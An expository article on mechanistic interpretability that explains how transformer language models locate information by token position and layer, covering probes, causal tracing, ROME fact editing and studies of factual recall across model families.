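# Token position as the location of an encoding in transformer language models

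## Positions, layers and what it means to locate an encoding

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of its vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this type.

A transformer language model keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and revises each vector layer by layer, rather than condensing its input into one summary vector. Researchers often report that a model "represents" a city, a grammatical number or the sentiment of a sentence. In a transformer, locating that encoding also requires specifying a layer and a token.

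### A grid of vectors

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) draws the computation as a grid. One of its prompts, "The Space Needle is in downtown", is a good example because it has one expected continuation, "Seattle". The prompt has seven tokens because the tokenizer splits "Needle" into two.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
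| Token | The | Space | Need | le | is | in | downtown |
| Token that follows | Space | Need | le | is | in | downtown | Seattle |

Each token position is a column of the grid and each layer is a row. Let h(i, l) stand for the vector at position i after layer l. This vector is the hidden state at that position and layer, and the whole series of them up one column is the position's residual stream. The bottom entry, h(i, 0), depends only on which token stands at position i and on the number i itself. Every layer then makes two additions:

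h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a(i, l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i, l) that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network. For this prompt, a model with 48 layers would compute 7 × 49 = 343 hidden states, counting the bottom row. Any of them could in principle hold information about Seattle.

Because the rule only ever adds, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, can write any hidden state as the starting vector plus the sum of everything that attention and MLPs have contributed since. By default, then, nothing disappears from a column. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution, but only by adding its opposite. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step, which the survey also leaves out of its notation.)

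The MLP applies the same transformation at every position, using only the state at that position as input. It could turn an encoding of a tower into an encoding of the tower's city at the same position.

### Attention and the causal mask

Traffic between columns is the business of the attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. For every position, a head multiplies the state from the layer below by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

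w(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix W, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

output at i = [ Σ over j ≤ i of w(i, j) v(j) ] W

Suppose that at position 7 ("downtown") a head gives position 4 ("le") a weight of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 over the remaining positions. The stream at "downtown" would then receive from this head mostly a transformed slice of the state at "le". Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from there. So a large weight on "le" doesn't prove that the head moved information about Seattle, because the slice could contain something else.

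The condition j ≤ i in both formulas is the causal mask, which lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP acts on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions, and only forwards.

Under causal attention, the state at "le" is the same vector whether the text continues with "is in downtown" or "opened in", so any information it holds about Seattle is there regardless of whether the text later calls for a city. The state at "Space" is computed without access to "Needle" and can at most encode a prediction that "Needle" comes next. Attention in each layer reads the states produced by the layer below, so information that first appears at "le" after layer 20 can reach "downtown" at layer 21 at the earliest. The top-layer state at "le" is used only to predict the next token, since no further layer can carry its information to other positions.

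Because later tokens never alter earlier states, a model that is generating text can store the keys and values of all past positions instead of recomputing them. This store is called the key-value cache (KV cache). Every later position gets information about earlier positions through it, so the cache itself is a candidate for the location of a representation.

### The offset between a token and its prediction

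Language models assign a probability to a whole text by multiplying conditional probabilities, one for each token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to make this product large over a huge body of text. Each position supplies one factor, so training pushes the top-layer state at position t towards predicting the token at t+1. In the column labelled "le", for example, the top-layer state is trained to predict "is".

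The input token that labels a column is therefore a poor guide to what the column contains in higher layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this by training simple classifiers to recover the input token from its own hidden state. The classifiers succeeded easily in the earliest layers, but their accuracy then fell, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the top, where, according to the paper, the training objective increasingly shapes the states.

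Because of the offset, the model's answer comes from the top-layer state at position 7, so if the model answers "Seattle", that state must favour "Seattle". Finding the city at "le", three tokens and many layers earlier, would be a discovery because the answer does not already imply it there, as it does at position 7.

### What a claim about representation has to specify

*Representational Mode*, a page from an online guide to the evidence behind interpretability claims, asks that claims about what a model represents specify content, format and location. Content is what the model encodes, such as the city of a landmark. Format is the shape of the encoding, which may be a single direction in the space of possible vectors, a subspace of a few dimensions, or a curved surface. Location is the layer, the position and, where it matters, the component. The page gives "The model represents the indirect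 object" as an example of a bad claim because it specifies neither format nor location.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses an older philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the encoding, and its content, which is the external condition it encodes. Some well-known interpretability papers blur the two. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from them in which "feature" means a part of the network in one sentence and a property of the picture, such as a dog's snout, in another. Asking for a location only makes sense for the vehicle. For example, one can ask which vectors encode the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

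The claim that a model "represents the Space Needle's location" means different things depending on where the encoding is. If it is the state at "le" in the middle layers, the city is available before any question arises, and the same vector would be present in a sentence about the tower's height. If it is the state at "downtown" halfway up, the city may have arrived there only after the text made it relevant. If it is the state at "downtown" in the top layer, the claim means little more than that the model gives the right answer. All three readings fit the output "Seattle" equally well. Interfering with the state at "le" in a late layer would help distinguish them, because it would disrupt an encoding that is still only at "le" but not one that has already moved to "downtown".

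Barez and colleagues warn that a structure which researchers find and can manipulate may be only one of several internal encodings of the same concept. Evidence can therefore support the claim that the city is at "le" after layer 20, but the claim that it is nowhere else requires a search of the rest of the grid.

### Decodable and causally used

A claim that a hidden state encodes some information can rest on either of two findings. The information is decodable if an outside observer can read it out of the vector. It is causally used if altering it changes the model's output. Authors disagree about which of these the word "represents" should require. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) assigns what activations encode to a "representational" level of evidence and causal use to a separate "mechanistic" level. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*,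 requires more: the state must carry the information, the system must use it for its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. On that view, a state at "le" that carried Portland, and so led the model to answer "Portland", would be a misrepresentation, which would explain the error. Harding's standard is more useful for explaining behaviour, but much published evidence shows only decodability, so it helps to distinguish the two findings.

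The usual test of decodability is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from one layer and position to predict a property of the input. A linear probe multiplies the state by a matrix, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself, so its success can mislead. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word type a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model has not encoded these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task.

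They tested ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, but the results still illustrate the problem. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The real-task scores are nearly identical, but selectivity, the gap between real and control scores, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second result gives much weaker grounds for saying that the vectors encode grammar. Locating the encoding in a particular layer is even more awkward, because the answer depends on the measure. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

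Position can also be a confound. If the property in question is more common at early positions than at late ones, a probe can score well just by detecting where in the text a state comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only cue. All 50 probes at the reported layers beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

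Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be decoded. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets. Predicting a closing bracket in these strings requires finding its unmatched opener. The nesting depth could be decoded from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the depth probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the second-layer head from reading the position of the matching opener reduced accuracy on distant bracket pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random position reduced it by 0.014.

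Further tests by Sharma and colleagues indicate that the model uses the depth signal, since the decoded directions help to compute where the head reads from. Toy models may differ from large ones, but a milder gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses also appears at scale. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

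To establish causal use, researchers intervene on the model, most cleanly by swapping a state between two inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this interchange intervention in general form as running the model on a base input while fixing some internal variables at the values they would have had on a source input. If the base is "The Space Needle is in downtown", the source could be "The Willis Tower is in downtown", where the right answer is "Chicago". Researchers run the model on the source and save the hidden state at the last token of the tower's name after some layer l. They then run the base, replace h(4, l) with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "Seattle" to "Chicago", the state at that position and layer carried something that the model uses to name the city. Two related methods are causal tracing, which restores single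 clean states in a run on corrupted input, and attention knockout, which blocks attention from one position to another.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that such swaps are useful because they give evidence about both what a state encodes and what role it plays. What a swap can establish depends on which part of the state is swapped. Replacing the whole vector carries over everything at that position, including the tower's height and owner if they are encoded there, so the result is evidence about location but not format. *PLOT* (2026) accordingly defines the target of a swap as a location together with a chosen set of coordinates or features. Swapping only the part of the state that a probe picks out also tests the format, provided the mapping from vectors to concepts is simple. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly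 initialised network appear to implement the hypothesis under test.

A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or the swap may have come too late. If attention has already copied the city from "le" to "downtown" by layer 25, the model will still predict "Seattle" after "le" is overwritten at layer 30, even if a probe can still clearly read the city at "le" in that layer. A swap at "le" in the top layer cannot change the prediction, because no other position reads that state.

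## Experiments that single out the last token of an entity's name

Much of the evidence that a model holds the Space Needle's city at "le" comes from two experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. In one, they damaged the model's input and looked for single hidden states that could restore the answer. In the other, they rewrote a small part of the weights to change the model's answer. Both experiments pointed to the middle layers at the last subject token, the final token of the entity's name. Later work mostly confirms the token but gives good reason to doubt that the model stores the fact in these layers.

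### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".

The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", then continues as normal. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" keep their original embeddings, so the model still has the information that the text calls for a city, but it has lost most of what identified the tower.

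The last run repeats the corrupted one with a single repair. At one position i and one layer l, the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the one they saved from the clean run, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. They do this for every position and layer in turn. Two differences in probability summarise the outcome:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

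indirect effect of h(i, l) = P(Seattle, corrupted with h(i, l) restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much restoring one vector raises that probability again. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a close variant of the prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state at "le" brought the probability up to 0.5, the indirect effect would be 0.499.

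*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) instead measures the repair by the gap between the model's raw scores for the true answer and a chosen false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in".

Restoring h(4, 15) repairs the column at "le" only from layer 15 upwards. "The", "Space" and "Need" remain corrupted in every layer, and the states at later tokens already include information from corrupted states in the layers below. If restoring this one vector still brings back the answer, that vector must carry most of the information about the subject that the model needs.

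### Results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last subject token had its largest average effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points, just under half of the loss.

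States at the prediction position in the top layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was the peak at the last subject token, many layers and often several tokens earlier.

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately to see which components were responsible. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. At the prediction position, attention mattered more. Both figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output generally did almost nothing. They are therefore comparable with each other but not with the 8.7 points for a single hidden state, which already includes what the lower layers have added.

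The averages also hide a lot of variation between facts. If one picks the best ten consecutive layers of MLP outputs for each prompt, the average probability of the right answer rises to 23.6%, close to the clean value. Picking the best of many options inflates this figure, but the result still suggests that the decisive layers differ between facts.

A large indirect effect at "le" doesn't yet mean that the state there encodes Seattle. It might only encode which tower the text is about, leaving later layers to look up the city, and restoring it would repair the answer just as well. Meng and colleagues tested for this by restoring a state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention outputs produced no such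 transition. The low-layer states therefore depend on MLPs further up the same column, and by the higher layers the MLPs have finished whatever they contribute. (The next section covers what they add.)

An obvious reason for the peak to fall on the last token of the name is that, under the causal mask, this is the first position from which the model can attend to the whole name. The peak can move if an earlier token is informative enough. Meng and colleagues found that "Windows" was decisive when the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, and that "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric" when it gave the location of Mitsubishi Electric. "Madame" was the decisive token when the model named the place where Madame de Montesson died. That looks more like a guess from a French title than a recalled fact, but causal tracing can't distinguish the two when the answer is right.

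Meng and colleagues also tested whether the peak falls on the last subject token only because that is the last token to receive noise. When they added noise to the following token as well, the effects shrank somewhat, but the peak stayed on the last subject token.

### Editing a fact through its key

Causal tracing changes activations, which last for only one run. A fact that the model can output in any run must somehow be stored in its weights. Meng and colleagues designed an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether the MLPs at the early site store such facts.

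ROME treats the second of an MLP's two weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. The first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state at a position into a long vector k, which Meng and colleagues call a key (unrelated to the keys in attention). W then turns k into a value, v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. On this view, W stores many key-value pairs, and the key at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", retrieves a value with information about the Space Needle.

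Suppose that the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The procedure first finds the key k* for the tower by running the model on several texts that end in the tower's name and averaging the keys at its last token. Random words before the name keep the result from depending on one context. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, it replaces W with

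W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the new value minus the value that the table currently returns for k*, and the denominator is a number that scales this difference to the right size. The matrix C measures how strongly the components of keys vary together in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C gives more weight to what is distinctive about this key and less to directions that many keys share. The product of a column vector and a row vector has rank one, which gives the method its name.

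Multiplying out shows that the edit does what it should:

W′k* = Wk* + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*

For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, that number is the cosine of the angle between k and k*. A key at right angles to the tower's would give the same output as before. If a similar landmark's key had a cosine of 0.5 with the tower's, its output would shift by half of the correction towards Paris. The formula chooses the update that changes the outputs for the other stored pairs least overall, but it still affects entities whose keys resemble the tower's.

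The new weights apply at every position, so an edit's position means the position its key comes from. Meng and colleagues checked the tracing result by taking the key from each layer and token in turn. They scored the edits on statements from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false claims that they built for this purpose. A good edit makes the false answer more likely than the true one, carries over to paraphrases of the prompt, and doesn't change answers about similar entities. Edits carried over best when the key came from the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Edits with keys from earlier or later tokens failed on paraphrases, changed answers about other entities, or both.

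In a larger test on 7,500 statements, ROME edits at layer 18 made the false answer more likely for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrased ones. For similar entities, the edited model preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same statements also reached 100% on the original prompts, but the model then preferred the correct answer for similar entities only 40.4% of the time.

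The agreement between the two experiments supports the storage claim less than it appears to, because the paraphrases keep the wording of the subject and change the words around it. A key from "le" will therefore occur in every paraphrase, while a key from "downtown" will be missing from a prompt that ends in "is located in the city of". A key from "Space" would also occur in every paraphrase, but it would occur in the name of every other entity that starts with that word too. Editing at the last subject token should therefore work best regardless of where the model originally stored the fact, because that is where the key reliably identifies the entity.

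### What the edits leave unchanged and what they disturb

ROME edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This fits the account of the mechanism, because the edit responds to a key that arises at the last token of the tower's name, and a prompt that starts from the city contains no such token. "The fact" in these experiments is therefore narrower than a person's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle, which would normally work in both directions.

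An edit can change other properties of the entity, a problem Meng and colleagues call essence drift. After an edit to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Other edits succeed only partially. After an edit to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, the larger model GPT-J generated text saying that his parents were from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found that those produced after ROME edits were more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than those produced after constrained fine-tuning.

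The best layer to edit depends on which failures one counts, including these side effects. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by having GPT-J write short descriptions of each entity before the edit, then checking how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to them. On this measure, later layers were generally better to edit than earlier ones, roughly the reverse of the trend on the other scores. When they averaged all the scores, the layers differed less and the best layer shifted slightly towards the middle.

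### Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

If editing works because it overwrites a stored fact, edits to a fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds it. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only as averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J answers correctly. GPT-J has 28 layers, and ROME edits layer 6 by default. For many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

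For each fact and layer, they recorded the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

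Those percentages are hard to interpret because nearly all the edits succeeded, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28. Layer 28 is the top layer, so an edit there at the last subject token comes too late to affect the prediction. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between layer 28 and the other layers.

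The finding also holds when edits succeed less uniformly. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from fine-tuning on a task built to resemble causal tracing, in which the model had to give the true answer to a prompt with a noised subject. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers made little difference.

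These results concern the choice of layer, since Hase and colleagues didn't vary the token at which the edits took effect. For each layer, they used the largest tracing effect at any token, and they got the same result with the effect at the last subject token alone. They accept that causal tracing helped to reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would give stronger evidence about tokens too. Such a comparison could show, for example, whether an edit about Windows Media Player works better at "Windows" than at "Player".

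Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. For example, an edit at layer 6 that strongly promotes "Paris" could outweigh what layers 10 to 15 contribute about Seattle. They state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, editing can change the output at states other than the ones that causal tracing shows to carry the information during a run.

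In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) look for the smallest set of layers that has to process an entity's name before the model can produce a given attribute. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first find the earliest layer after which they can freeze the state of the name and still get "German". Below that point, they try to skip layers by feeding the output of one layer directly into a later one. The skipped layers carry states from a run on the same prompt about Bill Gates, so they can't supply anything about Merkel. In the paper's illustration, the model still answers "German" when her name's embedding goes straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 goes straight into layer 8.

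In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that most attributes needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and that the required processing ended in the early to middle layers. For most facts, at least one other set of layers would also suffice, usually deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses. If computing an attribute takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by altering any one of them, even if the knowledge doesn't come from that step. Since Hochman and colleagues move the tokens of a name together, their results don't distinguish the last token from the others.

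The evidence supports the claim about position better than the claim about a single layer. In the middle layers, the state at the last token of the name usually carries enough information to produce the answer. The claim that GPT-2 XL stores the Space Needle's city in the MLP at layer 18 goes beyond the evidence. Meng and colleagues themselves made a weaker conjecture, that any of the middle MLP layers could equally well store any fact.

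### Other model families

Most of this evidence comes from older GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact sentences that the models complete correctly. The last subject token stood out in all four families, but the component that mattered there varied. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effects, as in GPT-2 XL. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had unusually large effects. DeepSeek's LLaMA-based model behaved like the LLaMA models, so the pattern seems to come from the base model.

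Choe and colleagues ran a further test that complicates this result. They restored a clean hidden state but held either the attention output or the MLP output at its corrupted value in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared, to the nearest whole per cent.

| Model | MLP held at corrupted value | Attention held at corrupted value |
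|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By these figures, the MLPs are essential in every model, and attention matters least in the two models where restoring it had seemed so effective. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that attention can route information around a blocked layer. They therefore used a cruder intervention, setting the attention or MLP updates at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's 50 top tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention substantially lowered that count in the Qwen-based models, and they conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

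That conclusion is stronger than the tests support. The word count measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, which it can do without giving the right answer. Early attention could also matter without storing anything. The state at "le" gets information about "Space" and "Need" only through attention, so zeroing early attention may only prevent the model from recognising the name.

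Choe and colleagues ran a check that counts against this alternative. They used 100 sentences with one-token subjects, which leave no name to piece together, and the Qwen-based models still showed stronger early-attention effects than the GPT models. However, this check used only restoration, and the severing results in the table are still hard to reconcile with storage in attention.

A model's family doesn't reliably predict its pattern either. GPT-2 Large has a strong early-attention effect, unlike the smaller GPT-2 models. LLaMA-3.2-3B shows no clear attention effect when Choe and colleagues restore states, but a clear drop when they zero early attention. Meng and colleagues had also seen more early attention at the last subject token in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to combine the name's tokens in one or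 two layers. Depth can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-2 Small and Medium have even fewer layers and no clear attention effect. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these predicted which pattern a model would show.

In all the models tested on sentences with one-token subjects, the effect rose at the token immediately after the subject. Choe and colleagues suggest that a single position is too little for the model to accumulate its information about the entity, so some of this processing moves to the next token. Their evidence for this explanation is thin, but the shift itself is a reason not to assume that the encoding is always at the last subject token.

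A replication from 2026 extends the result to a different kind of language model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, some of them autoregressive and some masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Zeroing out MLPs confirmed the early site. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights, also showed a smaller contribution from early attention. This agrees with Choe and colleagues that Qwen is different, but it leaves the MLPs as the main component there. (*PRISM Edit* (2026), which traces 500 time-dependent facts in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, takes the peak for ordinary facts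 from earlier work and so doesn't count as a separate confirmation.)

The diffusion models don't use a causal mask, so every position, including "Space", can read the whole name. The mask can't explain why recall peaks at "le" in these models. Dream may have inherited that peak from Qwen. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models than in the autoregressive ones, and recall was spread more widely over the grid, as one would expect if the mask accounts for part of the concentration on the last token.

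## How the last token comes to hold the entity's attributes

The column at "le" starts with the embedding of a fragment that ends many unrelated words. By the middle layers, the state there is usually enough to restore the answer "Seattle". In between, the model has to identify the name that "le" completes and add what it learned about that entity in training.

Because of the causal mask, the model usually can't identify an entity until the last token of its name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that at "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Station" or "Space Jam". But after "The", "E" and "iff", the model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower, with two tokens of the name still to come.

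Attention in the first layers gathers information from the whole name at its last token. MLP layers then add the entity's attributes at that position.

### Enrichment and the attributes rate

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call the second stage enrichment. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model completes correctly. To see what a hidden state contains, they treated it as if it were already at the top of the model. Normally only the top-layer state passes through the output matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the same step to any state:

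p(i, l) = softmax( U h(i, l) )

The tokens with the highest probabilities then roughly describe the state. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, they include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the list contains loose associations as well as facts.

Geva and colleagues turned this into a score. For each subject, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about it, split them into tokens and removed common words and word fragments. The remaining tokens form a set A of likely attributes, and

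attributes rate = (number of the 50 top tokens that are in A) / 50

If 24 of the 50 top tokens at "le" appeared in the passages about the Space Needle, the rate would be 48%. The rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher than the rate at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the prediction position.

The name's own embeddings can't account for this. Even the best-scoring token embedding in each name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. Averaging a name's embeddings gave lower rates, 4.1% and 11.5%.

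To find out which components add the attributes, Geva and colleagues set the MLP updates at the last subject token to zero over ten consecutive layers and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88%, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%. Removing attention updates in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

The small effect of attention is surprising, because "le" needs early attention to get any information from "Space" and "Need". The effect is probably small because the measure counts any related word. The last token of a name often suggests a topic by itself, and the MLPs can build on that without identifying the entity.

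These results place the layers that add the entity's attributes somewhat lower in the model than causal tracing did. The two findings are compatible because a restored state includes what the lower layers have added. Geva and colleagues conclude that factual associations are spread across the early MLPs as well as the middle ones.

### Limits of vocabulary projection

Training fits the matrix U to top-layer states. An early state could hold the same information along directions that U doesn't read, so a low attributes rate in an early layer doesn't show that the information is missing. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole rise, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where projection is more reliable. The removal experiment has the same problem, because zeroing ten MLPs could move the state away from the format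 that U reads. Some of the 88% may reflect that shift.

Projection also returns single tokens, while many entities have longer names. Later work used a different read-out method, described at the end of this section, and found entities in early-layer states even when their names were not among the projection's top tokens.

A high attributes rate is also weak evidence that the state ranks the attribute the prompt asks for highly. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where attention later moves the right answer to the prediction position, and found that the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. The state at "le" could therefore have a rate near 50% even if "Seattle" ranked far from the top.

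An intervention provides better evidence that the model uses the enriched state. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's enriched states with an early version in the input to later attention layers, attention produced the answer up to 50% less often.

### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

The attributes rate covers many kinds of attribute at once and gives little detail about any of them. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, instead studied one kind of fact closely in 2023. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts that ask which sport an athlete plays, each after one worked example about golf. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, all of whom the model assigned to the correct sport with a probability above 50%. (This filter probably let in some lucky guesses.)

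To read the sport from the state at the last name token, the team first built a linear probe from the model's own weights, using an attention head in layer 16 that carries the sport to the prediction position. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. Unlike a trained probe, this one can't learn the task itself, because its weights come from the model.

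In earlier layers, the probe's accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and levelled off at around layer 8. The probe was almost as accurate when the input was just the athlete's name. The model therefore retrieves the sport while processing the name, even if nothing before the name hints at sport.

The team then replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, which lowered accuracy only slightly. The name's tokens must therefore have largely finished exchanging information after the first two layers (0 and 1). With attention replaced, the later layers are a stack of MLPs that work on the last name token alone. When the team also removed the text before the name, accuracy was 85% using the MLPs up to layer 6 and reached 94% with more layers.

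For two-token names, the first stage can be simplified further by fixing the attention weights at typical values and replacing the output of the layer 1 MLP with its average. This lowered accuracy only modestly. With these changes, the state entering layer 2 is the sum of a first-name vector, a surname vector and a constant. The model places the two vectors in different subspaces, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname.

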